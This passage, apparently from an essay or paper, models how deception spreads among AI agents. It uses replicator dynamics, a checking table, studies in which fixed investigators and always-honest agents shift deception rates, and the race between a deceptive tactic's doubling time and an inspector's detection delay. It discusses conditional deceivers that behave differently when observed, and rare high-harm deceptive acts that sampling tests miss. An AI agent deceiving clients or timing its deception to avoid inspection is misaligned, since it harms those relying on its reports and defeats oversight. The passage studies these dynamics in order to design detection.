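A bacterium usually passes a useful mutation to its descendants, but an AI agent can adopt a rival's tactic without being related to it. Boudry and Friederich argue that sharing improvements across lineages weakens natural selection, because an improvement no longer benefits only the lineage where it arose. Their argument applies to selection among whole agents, but selection can still act on tactics, since the replicator equation also describes individuals that copy whoever is doing better.

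If agents copy successful tactics quickly, the proportions of honest and deceptive agents could fail to settle. In the first row of the checking table, deceivers settle at 33% if agents change tactics gradually. If every agent instead switched each week to whichever tactic would have done better the week before, deception would alternate between almost 0% and 100%. When almost nobody deceives, deceiving does better, so everyone starts. Clients then check every claim, which makes honesty the better tactic, so everyone stops.

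Defences can spread just as quickly, since all clients can adopt one client's test for false claims by the next day. The speed at which a new deceptive tactic spreads therefore matters relative to the speed at which a test that detects it spreads. Researchers could measure both speeds by recording when each first appears and when half the agents or clients have adopted it.

### Detection that people design

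Cooperating bacteria can poison cheaters, but they make less poison in total as cheaters replace them. People could inspect AI agents at the same rate however common deception became. In the last row of the checking table, clients check half of all claims even when deceivers are very rare, so deceivers die out. But it is hard to keep paying for checks during long periods when they find almost nothing.

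Song and colleagues tested a version of this by adding agents that never changed strategy. When any agent could meet any other, fixed investigators had their greatest effect at 20% of the population, which matches the threshold in the formula. At that share, about 80% of the agents that could change strategy told the truth. Adding more fixed investigators reduced the effect.

Agents that always told the truth increased deception among the others, because deceivers could always exploit them. On a grid where each agent had four neighbours, making 13% of agents permanently honest raised deception among the rest to about 85%. Adding honest agents when no one checks claims could therefore increase deception, at least in a game with these payoffs.

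Designed detection can also arrive too late. Suppose, for illustration, that the ratio of deceptive to honest agents doubles every week. Deceivers that start at 0.1% of the population reach about 20% after eight weeks and half after ten. An inspector that needs three months to recognise a new tactic would then face a deceptive majority, even if it could easily have removed the first few deceivers. Inspectors could measure how long after a tactic's first use the agents using it are excluded, and compare that delay with the tactic's doubling time.

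Hendrycks doubts that any one safeguard will be enough and recommends combining several, including automated inspection of models' inner workings and groups of AI systems that restrain dangerous ones. Such inspection would be especially useful against conditional deceivers, because it doesn't depend on observing them while they deceive.

### Small shares and large harm

If deceptive agents make up 1% of a population but each handles 100 times as many dealings as an honest agent, they take part in about half of all dealings. Deceptive acts also vary in harm, and a thousand exaggerated sales claims might do less damage than one false report that a power station is safe. Müller and colleagues' worry about rare failures applies here, because a test that samples ordinary behaviour could easily miss the most harmful act.

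Deception burdens clients even when it fails, because they spend effort checking claims. In the checking example, clients check 40% of claims whenever the two types coexist, whether deceivers make up 33% or 60% of agents. Deception succeeds in 20% of dealings in the first case and 36% in the second.

A market with deceivers might also look healthy until something goes wrong, as yeast populations with many cheaters did before a sudden dilution killed them. To measure the harm, researchers would therefore need to count deceivers and record the losses from each deceptive act, including the rare large ones. They could also briefly pause checking in a simulated market and see whether honest agents recovered afterwards.
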